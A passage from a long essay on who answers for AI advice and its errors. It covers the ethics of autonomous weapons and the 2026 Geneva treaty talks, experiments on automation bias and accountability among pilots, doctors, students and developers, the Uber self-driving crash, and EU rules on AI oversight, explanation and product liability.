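Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They classify weapons by purpose. Lethal weapons are meant to kill or permanently injure people, and non-lethal ones are meant to incapacitate people without lasting injury or to destroy equipment. A non-lethal weapon may still kill someone by accident, so they require the army to reduce this risk to the lowest possible level, though they do not say what level would be acceptable.

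They rule out lethal weapons because the person who takes the gambit risks other people's lives. This is clearest with civilians. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from military targets, and a weapon that may unpredictably select a civilian does not meet this requirement.

The case of enemy soldiers is less clear, because they may have given up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this for the sake of argument, but they think soldiers give up the right on the understanding that both sides will follow certain rules, including one against wanton or cavalier attacks. If a weapon kills a soldier whom nobody intended it to attack, he has died because someone lost a gamble he never agreed to.

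They allow that an army might be justified in using such weapons if its country's survival depended on it. But they think such emergencies are rare, and they worry that armies would too easily see the weapons as necessary because the weapons are so much faster than people.

This is a better argument than saying that the stakes are too high, because it explains why a volunteer's willingness to take the blame is not enough: the people she endangers did not agree to the risk. But non-lethal weapons can also injure people who did not agree to the risk, destroy their property or restrict their freedom. The main difference is that these harms are usually less severe and easier to repair.

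If so, it is odd to classify weapons by purpose. Suppose a weapon that disables trucks causes a fatal crash on one mission in 100, and a weapon that attacks gun crews kills the wrong person on one mission in 1,000. The truck weapon is non-lethal by Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, yet it is ten times as likely to kill someone it shouldn't. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that its risk of accidental death is too high for the gambit to be permissible. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on the level of risk rather than the weapon's purpose.

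One might also object that every army gambles with other people's lives when it fires artillery, because shells sometimes go astray. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that a shell does not choose a target. This difference matters if there is something especially disrespectful about a machine selecting a person to kill, but it matters less if the worry is that someone will die by mistake.

### What armies would do with the gambit

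The philosopher Bartek Chomanski accepts the limit to non-lethal weapons for the sake of argument, but doubts that the gambit would work even for those weapons. He imagines Jay, a senior officer who takes the gambit and whose weapon then injures people and destroys property in a way that nobody predicted. Taddeo and Blanchard would hold Jay morally responsible, but they don't say what should happen to him. Chomanski thinks Jay should face some legal, professional or reputational consequence unless there is a very good reason to spare him.

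Judging by past behaviour, an army would probably do nothing. Chomanski's main example is the 2021 Kabul drone strike, for which the Pentagon punished nobody. He also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which found that American military justice relied largely on soldiers' own accounts, and that a commander could stop a prosecution even when his own conduct might be in question. If armies treat deaths this way, they are unlikely to be stricter about broken windows and injured bystanders.

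People outside the army may not be much better at holding officers accountable. Voters and politicians tend to know little about foreign policy, and Chomanski cites a finding that only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010. He grants that officers might still feel responsible, or that outsiders might blame them, but he thinks the gambit would be seriously incomplete if the army did nothing.

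He then considers the opposite possibility, that the army does hold people accountable. Officers might become too cautious, because others would blame them for harm a weapon caused but not for harm it could have prevented. In one example, Kay has good evidence that using a weapon would be justified and could save innocent lives. An ethics audit is nearly finished, and using the weapon before it ends would break with normal practice. She waits because nobody will blame her for waiting.

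Chomanski compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which critics accuse of approving drugs too slowly for the same reason. In the early 1980s Henry Miller led the agency's review of human insulin made by gene splicing. His team was ready to approve it after four months, although the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because approving it so quickly would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the approval from the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on holiday.

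Chomanski acknowledges that soldiers may be less timid than drug regulators, but he points out that United Nations peacekeepers rarely use force to protect civilians, even though most of their missions have allowed it since the Srebrenica massacre in 1995. He quotes two international lawyers who list several reasons, including that peacekeepers "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction".

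An army is unlikely to be both too lenient and too strict about the same event, but it could well ignore little-known harm to foreigners and punish whoever causes a public scandal. Officers would then learn to avoid scandals rather than harm. Chomanski concludes only that the gambit's supporters need to study both kinds of mistake, not that anyone should abandon it. One partial remedy would be for someone outside the chain of command to judge an officer's decision by what she knew at the time, including the likely consequences of doing nothing.

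The person accountable for the dosing tool would be in Kay's position, like a chief medical officer who takes the blame for overdoses but not for untreated pain. Ten families may blame her if doctors use the tool, but probably nobody will if she refuses it and 30 patients die.

### Comparing machines with people

Military writers continue to debate whether it can be wrong to refuse an AI system. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that it can, because a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise AI system accepts avoidable harm and does not escape blame for it.

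Filler also holds that armies cannot ethically or legally use a system they do not reliably understand in the setting where they plan to use it, and that a simple, predictable system may be better than an advanced one that nobody can understand. These two views seem to conflict if the system that would save the most civilians is also the hardest to understand. Filler partly avoids the conflict by requiring the AI system to be "rigorously constrained". A commander might understand where a weapon can go, what it can attack and when it will stop, without understanding how it recognises a tank.

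On this account, armies, rather than AI alone, create responsibility gaps, deliberately or through negligence, when commanders substitute a system's output for their own judgement. Filler thinks a commander who sets the limits of an operation has delegated its execution but not her responsibility for it. This argument works well if she set the limits carelessly. If she set them carefully and the weapon did something unforeseeable within them, it is unclear why she should be to blame rather than merely answerable.

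All of this assumes that somebody knows whether the machine is better than the people it would replace, which Bo doubts in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Armies lack statistics on how often human soldiers attack the wrong target, so there is no human baseline for a weapon's error rate. Tests on sample data may not show how a weapon will perform in a new place. States also have not agreed on how many errors would make a weapon unacceptable.

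The comparison may also be mistaken, because people and machines make many of their mistakes together. Programmers decide what counts as suspicious behaviour, such as frequently changing phone numbers. A system uses these assumptions to propose targets, and its proposals influence the officers who approve the targets. If an innocent man is killed because he bought several phones, it makes little sense to ask whether a person or the machine made the mistake.

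Bo replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that accountability gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers. Bo agrees that human warfare has such gaps but denies that they are inevitable. When an army calls a civilian's death a mistake, it may be hiding a failure it could have corrected.

A hospital can test a tool by running a trial and counting the deaths. The trial should compare doctors who use the tool with doctors who don't, since a tool that performs well by itself may do worse if doctors follow its advice in the wrong cases. Such a trial could produce evidence like the example of 30 deaths without the tool and ten with it, which an army probably could not collect. This is a reason to be more cautious about the weapon, even if both systems are equally likely to kill someone.

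### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 member states. In a joint appeal in August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that they first called for a ban in 2023, with 2026 as the deadline.

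For a while it looked as though negotiations might begin. In September the member states agreed on a document that could lead to global rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). In October a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed that they negotiate a treaty and finish a draft by 2028. The plan allowed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

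The states met in November and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted ninety-eight states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

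A group of government experts will draft an agreement during 2027 and 2028, and the states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published in December on the ICRC's law and policy blog, calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard's position is similar, but they might allow a weapon that only stuns people, which this ban would include. Under a ban, soldiers and civilians would also not have to depend on whether a particular officer is willing to take responsibility.

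### Permission beforehand and answers afterwards

The compromise combines two questions: whether a person may expose others to a risk, and what she owes them if it harms them. Agreeing to answer for the harm doesn't settle whether she may take the risk. For example, a driver may not go twice the speed limit just because he has promised to answer to the family of anyone he runs over.

The agreement of the people at risk can justify a person's decision to rely on an opaque recommendation, or help justify it. A viewer who signs up for a film service accepts that some of its suggestions will be bad. A patient can agree to the use of a dosing tool if her doctor tells her that nobody can explain its doses, and that they kill one patient in 1,000, compared with three in 1,000 when doctors choose the dose. A job applicant is less free to refuse, because she needs the job and every employer may use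 similar software, while nobody asks civilians in a war zone for their agreement.

A risk that someone has not agreed to needs some other justification. An unconscious patient cannot agree to the dosing tool, but her doctor can use it because it gives her a better chance of surviving. It is much harder to justify a risk to a civilian that mainly benefits someone else. A hospital may therefore be right to use a tool that nobody can explain, while an army would be wrong to use a weapon that was no more likely to kill.

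The more severe the possible harm, the harder it is to justify the risk. There has to be more to gain, the evidence has to be better, and the people at risk have a stronger claim to be asked. High stakes make it harder to get permission to use unexplained advice, but they do not rule out its use, because the alternatives may be worse.

Once harm has occurred, the duty to answer for it grows with its severity. The film service doesn't need to contact users about a bad recommendation, but the hospital does need to speak to the families of the ten patients who died, even if it was right to use the tool. Although the hospital can truthfully tell them that the tool prevented more deaths than it caused, a daughter may still want to know whether doctors would have saved her mother without it. If there is no way to find out, someone should tell her so.

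The duty is just as strong if the decision was wrong. Taddeo and Blanchard think nobody can take meaningful responsibility for what lethal autonomous weapons do, and conclude that armies should not use them. Suppose an officer uses one anyway, and it kills a family. It would be perverse if she owed the survivors less than an officer whose non-lethal weapon broke someone's arm. She owes them more. They can also blame her, because she should not have used the weapon.

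## Do people made accountable for AI advice check it?

People may be more careful with an AI's advice if they have to answer for it, which is one reason to make them accountable. Experiments can test this, but their results are easy to misread. Evidence that people accept accountability does not show that they check the advice better because of it, or that others will blame them fairly. A doctor may sincerely accept accountability and still not check the advice. If she does check it and makes an honest mistake, a jury may blame her anyway.

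### Pilots and students

In the best-known experiment, published in 2000 as *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight with the help of a computer that was sometimes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. People who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from this bias than people who did not have to account for anything.

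Without accountability, such mistakes were common. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a similar task in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching some gauges and a map. For half of them, a computer announced events that needed a response and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without the computer. The computer also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the computer was not.

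The students underrated the computer, so overrating it cannot explain why they followed it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who had the computer also did better, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. Warning people that a system makes mistakes may do little by itself, because these students already expected more mistakes than the computer made.

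Accountability had less effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a simulated cockpit and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer to employers and regulators for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report that students and pilots who felt accountable were more likely to verify the automation's output. Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this finding does not show that making a careless pilot feel accountable would lead him to check.

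Other results are more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless they were accountable. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that people made better decisions with AI advice when they were under pressure to perform well. But pressure to perform differs from having to explain oneself to someone, and a student in a laboratory has much less to lose than a doctor.

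### Doctors who accept full responsibility

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, published in July 2026, Liu and Wu came closer to testing what happens when a doctor signs a form. They recruited licensed physicians in China and analysed results from 96. Each doctor diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination. After giving a first diagnosis, the doctor saw a diagnosis and rationale from the language model GPT-5.2 and could revise the first answer if the two differed.

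Before starting, doctors in three of the groups acknowledged a statement about who was responsible. One statement made the doctor fully responsible, and another split responsibility equally between the doctor and the AI's developers. The third, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, came with reminders of the doctor's responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Group (24 doctors each) | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control group, with 95% confidence interval |
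|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.4 points higher (8.9 lower to 9.8 higher) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 9.6 points lower (19.9 lower to 0.7 higher) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 12.5 points higher (4.3 to 20.7 higher) |

Accepting full responsibility made almost no difference on average, but the experiment had too few doctors to rule out a benefit of nearly ten points or a harm almost as large. The doctors had no patients and faced no penalty for a wrong answer, so the experiment tests the effect of reading and acknowledging a statement, which may be weaker than the effect of real accountability. This is still much like what happens in a hospital that only asks its staff to sign a form.

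The result for dynamic responsibility is promising, but its cause is unclear. Each group saw a prompt suited to its own statement before making a final diagnosis. Doctors in the dynamic group may have done better because the prompt came at the right moment, or because it gave them more useful instructions.

Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two. These changes went with better final diagnoses in one group and apparently worse ones in the other. A hospital therefore needs more than a count of how often its doctors follow an AI's advice to tell whether they are checking it. GPT-5.2 also gave reasons that the doctors could examine, so the experiment does not show that a similar reminder would help a doctor who sees only an overdose score.

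### Writing down a reason

Some organisations require people to record why they accepted an AI's suggestion. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested such a requirement with university students who had each written a short proposal for a data analysis. A language model gave each student eight suggestions for improving their proposal. The researchers had designed four of these to be bad, including one that cited nonexistent research. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion, but only some had to justify each decision in writing.

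| | No written reasons (65 students) | Written reasons (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who wrote reasons accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions and at least as many of the good ones, so writing reasons made them more selective rather than more suspicious in general. The difference in how many students accepted all eight suggestions could be due to chance, but the difference in accepting flawed suggestions is unlikely to be.

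The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" and "stronger evidence", and some rejected every flawed suggestion as "Not really necessary". An employer who kept such a record could show that someone had given a reason for each decision, but the record would be little use to someone asking for an explanation. The students were also anonymous, so they did not have to answer to anyone. The experiment supports making people give reasons when they make a decision, which an organisation could do without deciding who will take the blame later.

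AI-written text can also discourage scrutiny because it reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers revised scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters on average in the AI's abstracts and were more confident in those edits. The difference came mainly from qualities of the text, such as readability. Lighter editing could be reasonable if the AI's abstracts were better, but a readable abstract can still misreport a result.

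*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, which could be true of someone who checks one answer in ten. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment saw a warning that AI content can include mistakes, but those who did not have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

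### "It's my code"

Software developers have gone further than most professions in accepting accountability for AI output. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI-written code, found wide support for the norm "It's not AI's code, it's my code." Some organisations require whoever submits a code change to take responsibility for it and never shift that responsibility to the AI.

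The same discussions include many complaints from the colleagues who review these changes. One described receiving one or two thousand lines of code and recognising within five minutes that AI had written nearly all of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when it is unclear why someone made a change, whether anyone tested it or who will maintain it. A developer can therefore be formally accountable for a change but leave the checking to someone else.

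Reviewers now use AI too. Developers in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected to have to "review the AI review", and the study warns that they may remain formally accountable while it becomes less clear who has the authority to judge the code. According to earlier research described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), ordinary review makes one developer's responsibility shared by the team because colleagues answer to each other. An AI reviewer makes this harder because it cannot answer to anyone.

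None of this shows whether owning a change makes a developer check it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code labelled as written by a person or an AI. In another study, telling developers that a language model had written some code increased some kinds of checking. Both studies concern what developers were told about who wrote the code, and neither made some developers more accountable than others.

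### Feeling less responsible

Accountability may also fail to make people careful because they feel less responsible when they use an AI. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argued in 2006 that decision aids can erode users' sense that they are moral agents responsible for the outcome. More recently, Tao and colleagues cite a study in which people who accepted a lot of AI-written text felt less ownership of the result.

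Liu and Wu asked the doctors in their study how much credit they deserved for the diagnoses. Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups claimed less than those in the other groups, and also found the work less demanding and the collaboration more effective. The dynamic group still made the most accurate diagnoses, which suggests that taking less credit did not make its doctors careless.

Liu and Wu did not measure responsibility, which is not quite the same as credit. A doctor may admit that the AI had the better idea and still think it was her job to get the diagnosis right. This is a reason not to judge how careful people are by how strongly they say a decision was theirs. The study therefore can't show whether doctors in the equal group did worse because they felt less responsible, as Liu and Wu suggest.

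### How observers assign blame

When something goes wrong, other people decide whom to blame, and they may not care how carefully anyone checked. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 Americans. Both used real cases from Florida and recommendations based on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In the first, either an AI or a person advised the judge. In the second, either an AI or a human judge made the decision.

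People blamed the AI about as much as the human in both roles. Of the statements about responsibility, they agreed most strongly that both should justify what they had advised or decided, and least that either should take the blame or pay compensation. This suggests that ordinary people also separate answerability from blame, though the participants were younger and more liberal than the American public.

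In their first experiment, Lima and colleagues asked only about the adviser, not how much to blame the judge, who always followed the advice. People may have blamed the AI without blaming the judge any less, so the experiment does not show that a judge who follows an AI's advice escapes some of the blame.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 50.0% held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed when the AI had also missed it, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

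Whether it is fair to blame someone more for ignoring a warning depends on how often the warnings are false. When the researchers told mock jurors that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The radiologist had made the same decision in both cases, so a careful doctor's chances in court could depend on whether the jury hears about the AI's error rate.

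Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how mock jurors judge him. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he had looked both before and after. A second look is some evidence of care, so this difference seems more reasonable than one that depends on the AI's answer alone. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

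The participants read short descriptions and, unlike real jurors, did not hear experts or argue with each other. But doctors may respond to what they expect a jury to do. Grayson Baird, who worked on the 2026 study, thinks radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, the disagreement will be used against them. Suppose an AI flags 100 patients' scans and half of the patients are healthy. A radiologist who agrees every time will never have to explain why she ignored a warning, but she will send 50 healthy people for tests they do not need.

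Agreeing with an AI can also protect doctors. HealthExec describes an older experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors less liable if they had accepted advice to give standard care, but accepting advice to give unusual care did not protect them. If doctors are accountable to people who judge this way, they may check advice less, because their safest course is to accept it whenever it recommends standard care.

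### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the person nearest to the accident protects the system and the organisation behind it.

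People often apply the idea to the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

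Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the crash. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

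Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez was the only person criminally charged. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez does not fit Elish's description perfectly, because she had more control than a person who gets a sudden alarm and a few seconds to react. Her job was to watch the road, and she could have braked if she had been doing it. She was at fault, but she seems to have borne an unfair share of the blame, because Uber's failures made her lapse more likely and more dangerous. People who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, as Skitka's students did, and a company that relies on their attention should plan for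 this.

A second driver might not have solved the problem. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also found that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss events the computer failed to announce. A second driver would have helped only if Uber had made sure that at least one driver was watching the road.

The doctor with the overdose score could be a clearer example, especially if she has only a few minutes to decide. If the hospital makes her sign for every decision but gives her no way to check the score, her signature makes her easier to blame without making her patients safer.

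### Time, workload, training and authority

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who did not simply accept everything spent a median of about 297 seconds on the eight suggestions if they had to write reasons, and about 121 seconds if they did not. The difference is about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, someone who approves 100 recommendations a day would need about 37 more minutes, and longer if each decision were harder than accepting an edit. An employer who requires written reasons without reducing the number of decisions should expect many people to write perfunctory ones, such as "worth adding".

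Some software teams limit the workload instead. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* mentions reviewers who refuse changes of 500 lines or more, and teams that make developers review their own changes before anyone else does. Another way to save effort is to prompt people only when they disagree with the AI, as Liu and Wu did. They warn that doctors may start to ignore the prompts. The prompts also cannot catch mistakes that the doctor and the AI both make, and they work only if the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the advice.

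Making checking easier also helps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the AI cited its sources. This supports giving an accountable person sources she can look up, which may help her more than a persuasive account of the AI's reasoning.

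In the experiment with crews, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the computer failed to announce. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a badly designed interface can mislead even trained pilots. People also need to know the subject, because looking for longer does not help someone who cannot recognise a mistake. Many of Tao and colleagues' students recognised a faulty inference from the data, but they often accepted references to research that did not exist.

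The evidence about authority is weaker because none of these experiments varied people's power to reject the advice. Liu and Wu's doctors and Tao and colleagues' students could all refuse it without penalty. Refusing may be difficult at work. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services. One said that councils were "at the mercy of vendors", who might not act promptly on their complaints. Others described staff secretly using ChatGPT, so a manager could be accountable for a decision without knowing that AI had contributed to it.

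*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is an experiment, running until December 2027, in which people forecast product demand. It varies both how much they trust an AI tool and whether they are accountable for its errors. Until there is better evidence, an organisation could mix a few recommendations it knows are wrong into a training exercise and count how many its staff catch. If people who have signed for the system catch no more than people who have not, the organisation should stop counting the signature as a safeguard.

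## How do current rules assign accountability for AI outputs?

A hospital can choose what its staff sign, but the law determines much of what a signature commits them to, and the law varies by field. Courts punish lawyers for signing documents that cite cases an AI made up. A British act, by contrast, will protect the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car from prosecution for the way the car drives. Some rules require a person to check an AI's output, while others determine who pays when it does harm, which is often someone other than the person who checked it.

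### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires some others to be transparent, and leaves the rest unregulated. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a system can be high-risk because of its role in the safety of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. Herbert's hiring software is on that list. The overdose software would be high-risk because of its safety role if it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. A film service would normally not be high-risk on either ground. The Act resembles the compromise that allows unexplained advice only when little is at stake, but when the stakes are high, it requires someone to oversee opaque advice rather than forbidding it.

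*Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Article 26*, also from the European Commission, requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

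An employer can assign someone to be the overseer without her volunteering, and neither article makes her liable for anything. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If managers put a badly trained personnel officer in charge of software she does not understand, the managers have caused a breach, not the officer. This is roughly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, although ordinary negligence law still applies to doctors and anyone else who owes a duty of care.

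Article 14 is less clear about how much the overseer must be able to find out. It requires that she be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The available tools are poor for some systems, but the article does not explicitly prohibit using those systems. A developer could argue that an overseer needs only a clear account of the error rates, and of the groups the system gets wrong, to interpret a score.

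The article also says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this puts too much of the burden on developers, since the bias also depends on the setting where people work. They also question whether awareness is the right thing to require. Their doubt fits the experiment in which students followed a computer's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, since those students were already aware that it could be wrong.

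A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each verified it separately. Separate checks matter because crews of two missed as many events as people working alone. But national or EU law can waive the second check for police and border control, where a false match may do the most harm.

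None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the duties for systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027 and for those in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

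Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old overdose score indefinitely without the Act's oversight duties applying. The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

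### A right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* addresses answerability. It lets a person ask an organisation to explain a decision it made using a high-risk system if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

April could use this right to make Herbert's company tell her that software had ranked her and what part the ranking played in the decision. The article does not define what counts as a main element of the decision, so it is unclear whether the company must also find out why the software ranked her low. If the main element were only her low score, she would learn little from the explanation.

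The man who spent weeks in pain could not use this right, because it covers only systems on the Annex III list, which generally does not include medical devices. This is odd, since he needs an explanation at least as much as she does. The right formally took effect in August 2026, but probably no one can rely on it before December 2027, when the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk begin to apply.

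Data protection law may help him sooner. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a credit agency whose scores German lenders used, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet, it held that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. If doctors nearly always follow the overdose score, a court might treat the score itself as the decision, even though a doctor formally makes it. The company that calculates the score would then have to explain to the man how it used his data, which his doctor could not do.

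### Who pays under European law

The AI Act does not compensate people harmed by AI systems. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help them sue those at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that a parliamentary committee thought the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice to 6 October.

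Members of the European Parliament were still arguing in October 2026 about whether AI needs a new liability law. Socialist and Green members called for one, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That reply is weak because the AI Act sets rules for companies but provides no compensation to people injured when companies break them. A better reply would have been that Europe has another liability law on the way.

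The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer must compensate them even if it was not at fault, and no contract can remove this duty. The manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced because someone else, such as a doctor, also made a mistake.

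The directive addresses opacity by shifting some of the burden of proof to the manufacturer that chose to sell the opaque system. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which may be impossible if nobody can follow how the software works. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. The manufacturer must also disclose relevant evidence once her claim is plausible, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect.

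It also rules out the defense that Matthias imagined for his elevator makers, that the software had changed since the sale. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a software defect appeared later if it still controlled the software, for example because it could send updates. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning.

Even so, the executive who missed his meeting would get nothing. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to non-professional property and data. It covers financial loss only when that loss results from one of these harms, so it does not cover April's lost job. She may have a stronger claim under EU discrimination law, since an employer can be liable for indirect discrimination it did not intend. The man in pain would have to persuade a court that weeks of avoidable pain were a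 personal injury, and national law would determine whether he could recover anything for the suffering itself.

He would also face a more basic difficulty, because the manufacturer is liable for defects, and a mistake is not necessarily a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the manufacturer discloses that its score wrongly flags 17% of low-risk patients, and the score does exactly that, a court might not find it defective. Then neither a careful doctor nor the manufacturer would owe him compensation.

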